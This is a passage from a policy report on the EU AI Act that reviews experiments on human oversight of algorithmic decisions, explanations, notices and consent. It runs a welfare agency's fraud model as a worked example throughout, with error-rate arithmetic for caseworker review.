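| Transparency | AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably December 2027 in effect |
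| Transparency | GDPR, Article 15 (explanation of automated decisions) | Organisations covered by Article 22 | May 2018 |
| Individual consent | AI Act, Article 61 | Developers testing high-risk systems on people | 2 August 2026 |
| Individual consent | AI Act, Article 5 (intimate images) | Developers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| Decentralised control | No general duty; outside approval for some police face recognition | Police forces in the EU | 2 December 2027 |
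| Consent of a whole population | None | Nobody | – |

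## Experiments on human oversight

Article 14 will require that a caseworker be able to override the fraud model. Finding out whether people override a model at the right moments takes experiments, and researchers have run more than a hundred on how well people and AI decide together. In one that comes close to the oversight the Act describes, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, gave professionals advice from a discriminatory system and left them free to reject it.

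### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, wanted the professionals to choose between real people, so they first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to do two tasks. In one, people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and they could repay as much or as little as they liked. On average, they got 61 sums right and repaid 108 points.

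The team then trained models to predict who would do well, based on personal details. For each task, a "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which made it less accurate. In lending, its predictions were right 84.5% of the time, against 91.7% for the generic model.

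In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. A comparison group of 460 decided without AI, 474 had advice from the fair model, and 477 had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

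Most of the advice had little effect. Even when a model graded one applicant two levels above the other, the professionals picked the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the experiment, reports that bankers with the generic model chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, about the same as bankers without AI. If they had always followed the model, they would have got back 120 points, though that figure is probably too high because the team had trained the model on the same applicants.

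The advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also increased the bias against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce it. So people can reject a discriminatory model's advice nearly half the time and still discriminate, because the advice is consistently biased in one direction and their rejections do not consistently correct for it.

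The results also varied with the professionals' gender and nationality. The shift against women was stronger among men. The generic model's effect against Italians was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. German professionals had shown this bias when deciding alone, and they kept it when the fair model advised them.

The researchers also tested a worry that accurate, unbiased advice could help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager will hire a man over a woman unless she scores at least two points higher. Her true score is 7 and his is 6. A manager who knows these scores hires the man, but one who has to guess might put them at 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The researchers found no support for this worry, since the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

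Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants had little insight into this. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and people rated both kinds of model equally fair despite the warning. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

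This is good evidence against assuming that a warned professional will correct a biased model. It is weaker evidence about overseers who have information of their own, such as a caseworker who can phone a claimant's employer. The professionals saw the same six facts as the generic model and never learned whether their choices were right.

### Beating the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. The researchers expressed the differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which measures them in standard deviations.

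People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). If the law forbids an agency to let a model decide by itself, the relevant result is that people do better with a model than without one. If the agency may choose, it should compare reviewed decisions with the model's own. The combination beat both people and AI alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

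Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, two of which are enough to show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, oversight works best where the overseer hardly needs the system, but agencies seldom buy a system for work their staff already do better than it does.

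The kind of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does when deciding whether to stop a payment. They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain could have been due to chance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this view is too pessimistic. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis had a condition in which participants learned whether their answers were right. With that feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and no study assigned feedback at random, so the difference may come from something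 else about the studies. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because people who never find out when a machine is wrong have little chance of learning when to doubt it.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors have often relied too much on advice from machines, whereas the JRC's professionals relied on it too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between two results of automation bias, errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a caseworker makes an error of omission by paying a fraudulent claim because it has a low risk score.

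In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases first unaided and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model cited a source that the physicians thought supported its answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have read a source generously because they already believed the answer. Deferring to the model led them to accept both correct and incorrect advice, but it raised their accuracy overall because the model was usually right.

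*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second, on patients' treatment, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) gave doctors the AI's view as either a first or a second opinion. Both worked better than conventional resources, but doctors using the AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, the clinicians' diagnoses got worse.

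GPT-4 is now an old model. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right that adding a person makes results worse when the machine alone outperforms the person, doctors will find it even harder to improve on the results of current models.

Selective deference is another weakness and may be common in public administration. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) in which police officers tended to follow AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. Officers who do this are a poor check on the system because they approve its mistakes when they would have made the same ones.

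Human judgment has helped more reliably where people and machines judged separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone, because the two made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. Neither reviewed the other's answers, so this wasn't oversight in the sense of Article 14, but the result suggests that an overseer's opinion is most useful when formed before seeing the machine's answer.

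### What 105 reviewers would achieve

Suppose the welfare agency has caseworkers check every decision its model makes. At five minutes per claim, checking 10,000 claims a day takes 833 hours, or eight-hour shifts for 105 people. The model errs on 5% of claims. The caseworkers correct 60% of its errors but also wrongly overturn 3% of its correct decisions.

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. The final error rate is

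*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w* = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0485,

or 4.85%. The reviewers correct 300 errors a day and make 285 new ones, so the agency employs 105 people to be rid of 15 errors.

Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, or equivalently if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the model errs on 5% of claims, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. Here they are 20 times as likely. If the model errs on 1%, they must be more than 99 times as likely. In the next table, one number changes at a time.

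| Change | Final error rate | Effect on errors per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.85% | 15 fewer |
| Reviewers correct 80% of errors | 3.85% | 115 fewer |
| Reviewers correct 57% of errors | 5.00% | No change |
| Reviewers overturn 1% of correct decisions | 2.95% | 205 fewer |
| Model errs on 10% of claims | 6.70% | 330 fewer |
| Model errs on 2% of claims | 3.74% | 174 more |

Reducing needless overrides from 3% to 1% helps more than raising the catch rate from 60% to 80%, because the model makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. A better model makes review harder to justify because it leaves fewer errors to catch, and reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that when a model is usually right, people become more likely to accept its errors without noticing them. If reviewers caught only 35% of errors, the rate at which physicians resisted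 wrong advice that came with a supportive source, overturning more than 1.8% of correct decisions would add more errors than review removed.

The total number of errors also doesn't show who is harmed. In the original example the model wrongly stopped 30 honest claimants' payments a day, so the other 470 errors would be fraudulent claims that it let through. Reviewers who check everything restore 18 of the 30 payments. But they also wrongly stop 3% of the 9,230 honest claims that the model had correctly passed, which adds another 277. The number of honest claimants who lose their payments rises from 30 to 289 a day, even though the agency makes fewer mistakes overall.

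Review is much more worthwhile if caseworkers look only at the 300 stopped payments and can only release them. That takes 25 hours of work a day, or four people. At the same rates, they restore the same 18 honest payments and wrongly release 8 fraudulent ones. The agency would lose nearly all the benefit of catching fraud that the model missed, but it could look for that fraud by checking a sample of the payments the model did not stop.

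How often reviewers agree with a model does not show how good they are. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about how independent their judgment was. The agency's 105 reviewers would agree with their model 94% of the time while catching most of its errors. A reviewer who accepted every decision would agree 100% of the time, but one who overturned 6% of decisions at random would also agree 94% of the time.

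### Oversight as cover

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can cause harm beyond wasted money. The rules, according to Green, rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Where the assumption is false, the rules still reassure the public. An agency can then buy a model it could not have defended without the promise of review, and blame the reviewer when the model fails. Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms", in a passage that Wilson, Swana and colleagues quote in *Humanwashing* (2026).

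Some experimental evidence supports the claim that human oversight reassures people. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. People tend to see a machine's judgment as less fair than a human judge's. In at least some of the comparisons, this gap closed when a human consulted the algorithm and kept the final say. The ratings measure perceived fairness, so they could rise even if the human never caught a mistake.

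Madeleine Elish describes how a human reviewer can become a *moral crumple zone*. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice disrupted the airspeed readings, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in a situation they did not understand. Elish argues that people are bad at such last-minute handovers, so a design that relies on them sets the operator up to fail.

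At the agency, a caseworker with five minutes per claim would sign off about 96 decisions a day. If one of those decisions left a family without money, the file would show the caseworker's name but not the company's choice of variables. Unlike the problem of many hands, where nobody can tell whom to blame, a moral crumple zone makes it easy to blame someone, usually the person with the least power over the system.

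Wilson and colleagues use the word *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, for language that mentions a human to make a system look as good as possible. They object in particular to the phrase "human in the loop", because it suggests control where there may only be notification. A remotely controlled robot has a loop, because its sensors send information to a person whose instructions go back to the motors. Most decision systems have no such return path. Keeping someone "in the loop" can also just mean informing them, with no expectation that they will act.

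Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it. That is a useful test, but some of their other claims go too far. They infer from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The meta-analysis showed only that when an AI outperforms people, adding a person makes the results worse than the AI's alone. A team with a stronger AI can fall further short of that AI and still make better decisions than before. Wilson and colleagues also say that involving a human removes protection under the GDPR, but this is less true since the SCHUFA ruling, at least where the human relies heavily on a score.

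Green's argument is the most serious of the three. It shows that an agency shouldn't get credit for oversight until it has demonstrated that its own reviewers catch errors. But oversight can work, since people in the bird experiment improved on a machine that was right 73% of the time.

### Better designs

EDPS accepts much of this criticism and proposes ways to make oversight work. Green would go further and replace trust in individual reviewers with *institutional oversight*. Before adopting a model, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine the proposal and approve or reject it. EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, alongside human review.

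The proposals have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Measure | At the welfare agency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Caseworkers record their own view before they see the score | Experiments have found less over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* |
| Training on failures | Caseworkers practise on claims that the model got wrong | Research cited by EDPS found less automation bias |
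| Feedback | Caseworkers learn how the cases they decided turned out | A correlation in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis |
| Planted test cases | Files with known answers appear among the real ones | Security staff who screen X-ray images already work this way; its value for reviewing AI decisions is unproven |
| Two separate reviewers | Neither caseworker sees the other's answer | EDPS argues for it from safety-critical fields such as aviation |
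| Institutionalised distrust | Reviewers rotate, the agency publishes test results, and claimants can go to court | Untested as a whole |
| Institutional oversight | The agency proves its case before it buys the model | Untested as a whole |

Johann Laux proposes *institutionalised distrust*, which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be mistaken or biased. The EDPS points out that this might fail where the organisation's own norms are biased, and the JRC's interviews give some reason to fear that.

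Having caseworkers decide before they see the model's result is the best supported of these measures, but it is awkward to apply to the fraud model. If caseworkers see only stopped payments, they know the result before they open the file. The agency could hide it by mixing the 300 stopped claims with 300 that the model had passed. Reading 600 claims would take 50 hours a day, or seven people instead of four, but the added claims would also let the agency estimate how much fraud the model misses. The agency would still need a rule for claims that the model had passed but a caseworker suspected, such as sending them to a second person before stopping any money.

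Planted cases would give the agency its own values for *c* and *w*, which it otherwise has to guess. A small test would not be enough. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, a range that includes the example's break-even point of 57%. To know the rate to within three percentage points, the agency would need about 1,000 planted errors spread across its staff, and it would have to be sure of the right answer to each.

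A test of that size before purchase would provide roughly the evidence that Green wants. If the reviewers failed it, the agency could redesign the review, restrict the model to a narrower job or not buy it. The agency would have fewer choices if it tested its reviewers only after dismissing the staff who used to do the work.

AI systems could also serve as reviewers. They do not get bored, but they could rely too much on the tools they consult, as human reviewers do. *Trusting the Tool* tests for this weakness in language models that audit software.

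### Beyond a single session

According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study in the meta-analysis had one session with no practice, and the median number of decisions was 30. A caseworker who spent five minutes on each claim would decide that many in the first two and a half hours on the job. The professionals in the JRC study made 12 choices each.

It is hard to predict whether a longer study would find that oversight improves or worsens. Berger and colleagues used decision-by-decision data from three studies and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. But the EDPS warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare, and people who stop assessing claims themselves may lose the ability to do so. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to define and measure effects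 that change as people get used to an algorithm.

Short experiments are also bad at detecting rare failures. If a model made a particular disastrous mistake once in every 10,000 claims, a study in which 46 people each judged 30 ordinary claims would have an 87% chance of containing none. Researchers can add such mistakes on purpose, but participants then see them far more often than anyone does at work, and probably stay more alert.

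Volunteers in an experiment have no manager who wants the queue cleared, and they don't risk their jobs by overriding a system that turns out to be right. EDPS gives fear of such consequences as a reason why people with the formal power to intervene fail to use it, so an experiment that left this out would make oversight look better than it is. But volunteers also have no claimant in front of them and little reason to spend an extra hour checking a story, which could make oversight look worse than it is.

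Finally, the experiments keep the model fixed. In practice, a company that expects attentive reviewers might build a more careful product, or it might test less because it expects them to catch its mistakes. Green's central claim is that oversight rules have this kind of effect, leading agencies to adopt models they would otherwise have had to reject. To test this, researchers would have to compare the models agencies bought under such rules with those they bought without them.

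## Experiments on explanation, notice and consent

Disclosure at the welfare agency is supposed to tell caseworkers enough about the fraud model to catch its mistakes, and claimants enough to decide whether to accept it. Researchers can test whether it does by giving an explanation or a notice to some people but not others and comparing what they do.

### Explaining a biased algorithm

In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) asked 1,565 people to guess how many dots were in an image, over 16 rounds. Each image had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. Participants guessed, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again, earning more the closer they got. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled up the result. These areas were all at the edges, where there were fewest dots, so its estimates were far too low.

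The main comparison involved 1,263 participants in four groups. The first group had no help. The second saw which areas the algorithm had sampled and read how it calculated the total. The third learned the correct answer after each round, and the fourth had both kinds of help. In the table, a factor of 2 means a typical final guess was double or half the figure it was compared with.

| Group | Distance from the algorithm's estimate | Distance from the correct answer |
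|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2.6 | 2.2 |

People in the experiment who saw the explanation followed the algorithm less, but their guesses did not improve. The guesses may have got worse, though part of the apparent harm comes from participants who typed absurdly low numbers, including zero. Biermann and colleagues conclude only that the explanation did not help. Walter's summary in The Parliament Magazine, that people do not learn to disregard poor recommendations even when they receive an explanation, is too simple because it leaves out that they followed the algorithm less.

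Walter (2023) infers in *Human Oversight Done Right* that spotting a bias and correcting it are separate skills. If the agency told its caseworkers that the fraud model treats frequent changes of address as suspicious, they would know to doubt its scores for people who move often. But they would still have to call a landlord to find out which of those people are honest.

Telling participants the correct answers did improve their guesses. This experiment assigned that feedback at random, whereas Berger and colleagues had found only a correlation between feedback and better decisions. The feedback may not have taught participants much about the algorithm, however, because the last correct answer was also a good starting point for the next guess. The remaining 302 participants provide better evidence of learning. They had both kinds of help and saw images that suited the algorithm alternate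 with images that misled it, and they followed the algorithm more closely when it was accurate.

### Explanations that people can check

Other researchers have found that explanations reduce *over-reliance*, or accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its choice by highlighting a path through the maze, and when it was wrong, the path went through a wall.

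In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. In the second, the explanation listed the same path in words ("left, up, right"), and over-reliance was about as high as with no explanation. In the third, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

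Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by suggesting that people check an answer when checking takes much less effort than doing the task themselves, and when the benefit of being right justifies that effort. In a small maze, people can find the exit as easily as they can check a path. In a large one, checking a highlighted path saves them a lot of work, but checking a long list of directions doesn't. Consistent with this explanation, over-reliance fell when the researchers raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents.

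The mazes are unusual because the explanation contains proof of the mistake. Some explanations of a fraud score could come close. A caseworker who reads "The claim states an income of €400 and the tax record shows €900" can compare the two documents, but has nothing to check if the explanation is only "The pattern of this claim resembles past fraud".

### Explanations that people simply believe

People often accept an AI's answer more readily when it comes with an explanation that is hard to check, whether or not the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Participants agreed with 78.2% of Theta's wrong answers when there was no explanation and 82.8% when there was one. Agreement with correct answers rose more, from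 67.2% to 78.2%.

Links to sources had a better effect. When shown without an explanation, they lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68.2% and raised agreement with correct ones to 73.4%. Participants also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). One contradictory explanation contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

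*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how explanations can improve decisions without helping people catch an AI's mistakes. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They followed 74.6% of the correct advice when it came with explanations, compared with 69.9% when it didn't. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations led to more correct decisions because people deferred more to an AI that was usually right.

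Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. This was worse for catching errors. If the AI is right with probability *q*, and people follow its correct advice at rate *a* and override its wrong advice at rate *o*, their accuracy is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*o*.

With the separate verdicts, people followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but caught fewer of the AI's errors (35.8%, down from 41.9%). With an AI that is right 75% of the time, these changes raise accuracy from 62.8% to 65.0%, but they would have lowered it if the AI had been right less than about 55% of the time. The drop in errors caught occurred when the two verdicts agreed. People then caught only 25.0% of errors, down from 37.5%, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

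Caseworkers who review the 300 stopped payments are in a similar position, because the model is right about 270 of them. If an explanation changed their behaviour as much as the separate verdicts did, they would correctly uphold about 13 more stops a day and restore about 2 fewer legitimate payments. The agency's accuracy would improve, but the people the review is meant to protect would be worse off.

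### Explanations for doctors

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists, randomly divided into four groups, each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

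But the model was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis and 65% for its first choice when it gave a list. The format's advantage for radiologists remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, though this also removed many of the cases where the model's help mattered most. Radiologists who saw reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, roughly as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. The experiment therefore supports using the format, but is weak evidence that reading the reasoning helps doctors catch errors.

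Results from skin cancer diagnosis are also mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a 2024 study of 116 clinicians, found that explanations added no accuracy beyond the AI's prediction. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, found that explanations raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of the dermatologists got worse. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the areas that had influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

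The results of these experiments probably differ in large part because the explanations let people do different things. A path drawn through a wall exposes a mistake, while a link lets people look for one. A fluent paragraph mostly gives people a reason to agree, and a description of a flawed method can show them that an estimate is wrong without showing them the right one. Experience with AI also mattered in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), where written explanations led people without it to switch to a wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with it. Training may narrow that gap. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance.

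### Do people read notices?

Claimants have less time and training than caseworkers, and older research on online terms suggests that people often miss what they are agreeing to. In the 2010s, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictional social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service that let the network share data with their employers and required them to hand over their first-born child.

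Shortening a notice does not reliably help people understand it. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton reported in 2016 that simplified privacy notices, including a warning label, had little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to share.

Comprehension checks have done better, at least in medicine. In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of consent procedures for medical research. Scores improved in all five trials in which researchers quizzed people and then went over their mistakes, though people may only have memorised the answers. Longer conversations with a member of staff helped in three of five trials, and videos or computer presentations helped in only three of twelve.

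Defaults can change people's answers without changing what they know. In a 2002 study by Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse, about 48% of people agreed to hear about further health surveys when they had to tick a box to say yes. When they had to tick a box to say no, about 96% were counted as agreeing. In a 2020 study of cookie banners by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. At least some people must have clicked "accept" to avoid extra clicks rather than to express a preference.

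Recent experiments with AI products suggest that people still don't look at much of what companies disclose. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of 308 participants never clicked a source. When the AI system, Theta, was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

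Even people who have a choice may undervalue the better option. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, let people pay for better recommendations. They were willing to pay something but underestimated how much they would gain. For each extra dollar of estimated gain from the better algorithm, they offered only 15 cents more on average. A real alternative can therefore put little pressure on a company if customers don't value it enough to switch.

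A notice can also change the behaviour that a system predicts. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, told people the scores an algorithm had given them. When the scores were badly wrong, people's behaviour moved towards what the scores predicted. If an agency told honest claimants only that they were "high risk", some might stop cooperating, and the agency might take this as confirmation. Telling them which record looked inconsistent would let them correct it.

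### The cost of admitting to AI

People often think less of work once they know that AI contributed to it. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. The experiments had over 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%, and clients' trust in graphic designers who used it fell by 20%, according to AZ Big Media's *Researchers discover disclosing AI usage can backfire*. Neither softer wording nor compulsory disclosure removed the effect. But people were trusted even less if someone else revealed their AI use than if they disclosed it themselves.

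The effect is also robust for creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 people rated the same kind of writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped. Michigan Ross, the business school that lists the study among its faculty research, cautions that creative writing triggers different reactions from other uses of AI. Disclosure may also change opinions more than behaviour. Martin Abel gave 654 people a short story labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. They rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI's work, but spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it.

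In *The disclosure dilemma*, Long and colleagues (2025) showed 1,500 people public health messages. Those who learned at the start that AI had written the messages found them less credible and remembered 17% less of the information. Those who learned only afterwards lost trust in the source. Without a disclosure, people did not suspect that AI was involved, so an agency that does not disclose its use of AI can expect to avoid these effects until someone finds out.

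These findings give organisations a motive to hide their use of AI, but they don't show that disclosure is a mistake. If knowing about the AI changes how much people trust a message, the information matters to them, and consent without it is not informed. A drop in trust may be appropriate where people had assumed that a person did the work. The loss of learning is harder to dismiss, because someone who forgets advice about antibiotics may be worse off for having been told that an AI wrote it.

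### Reasons and appeals

Explaining an unwelcome decision can make it easier to accept. In a 2016 study of 103 students in an online course, René Kizilcec adjusted the grades that students had given one another. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they had read a short explanation of how the adjustment worked. A more detailed explanation, which included the raw grades, removed this benefit.

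In a 2023 study, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about a fictional loan decision to test the effects of explanations, human oversight and the ability to appeal. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the ability to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect, although Chen and colleagues' much larger study of court decisions found that it made algorithms seem fairer. Perhaps people expect more humanity from a court than from a lender, or perhaps 267 people were too few to reveal a modest effect.

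All of these results concern only perceived legitimacy, and people can accept a decision that is wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which explanations with no useful content increased trust. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2022) found that adding a person made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. An appeals office that rejected every case might also raise satisfaction if nobody published its record.

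A persuasive explanation could even do harm. Suppose the agency wrongly stops an honest claimant's payment and sends a letter that makes the decision sound reasonable. If the claimant gives up, the agency receives fewer complaints, but nobody corrects the mistake. The agency should judge its letters by how many wrongful stops people successfully challenge, not by how satisfied recipients say they are.

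### A consent procedure for the welfare agency

Individual consent suits the company's trial on 500 claimants better than the live fraud check, and the AI Act requires it for the trial. The trial would measure wrongful stops among honest people reasonably well, but it would provide little evidence of how much fraud the model catches, since few fraudsters would volunteer.

The agency could build the procedure in four steps.

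1. *Notice.* Before the model scores anyone, the agency sends a one-page letter. It explains that a company's model will check the claim, which records it uses, that a high score can stop the payment, and who will answer for mistakes. The experiments on disclosure support telling people at the start, because being found out later costs more trust. They do not show that a one-page letter is enough for people to understand.

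2. *Comprehension check.* The claimant answers three questions, such as "What happens to your payment if your score is high?" With four options each, someone who guesses has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right. Claimants who make a mistake read a correction and answer new questions in different words, which makes memorising less useful. Those who fail again talk to a member of staff. Medical trials support both the quiz and the conversation, though the agency's claimants may differ from research patients.

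3. *A real alternative.* The claimant chooses between the trial and the existing procedure, with the same payment date either way. Both buttons are equally prominent and neither is selected in advance. There is strong evidence that layout and defaults affect the answer. If about 48% agree, as in the health survey study, the agency must invite roughly 1,040 people to recruit 500. A box ticked in advance might cut that to about 520, but many of the recruits would not have decided anything, and the GDPR does not accept such boxes as consent. Schleef's results suggest that people also need help to see what each option is worth, so the page should show known error rates for both. The caseworker who decides the claim should not learn who refused, so that claimants need not fear the consequences of saying no.

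4. *Withdrawal.* Every message from the agency includes a link for leaving the trial. Using it releases any payment that the model has stopped and sends the claim to a caseworker, who does not see the score. This step rests on the law and on the meaning of consent more than on experiments. The evidence on defaults does suggest that few people will reconsider unprompted, so the agency should ask again each month.

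The agency can also test the procedure before relying on it. Suppose 60% of claimants pass the comprehension check after reading one version of the letter, and the agency hopes a second version will raise this to 75%. If it sends each version to about 150 people chosen at random, it has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

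## Measurements of what AI developers disclose

In its letter, the agency can tell claimants only what it knows, and much of that has to come from the company that built the model. The main attempt to measure how much developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from several American universities has published three times since 2023. It covers *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A specialised fraud model would fall outside the index, but any gaps in what a foundation model's developer discloses would also affect fraud tools built on that model.

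### How the index works

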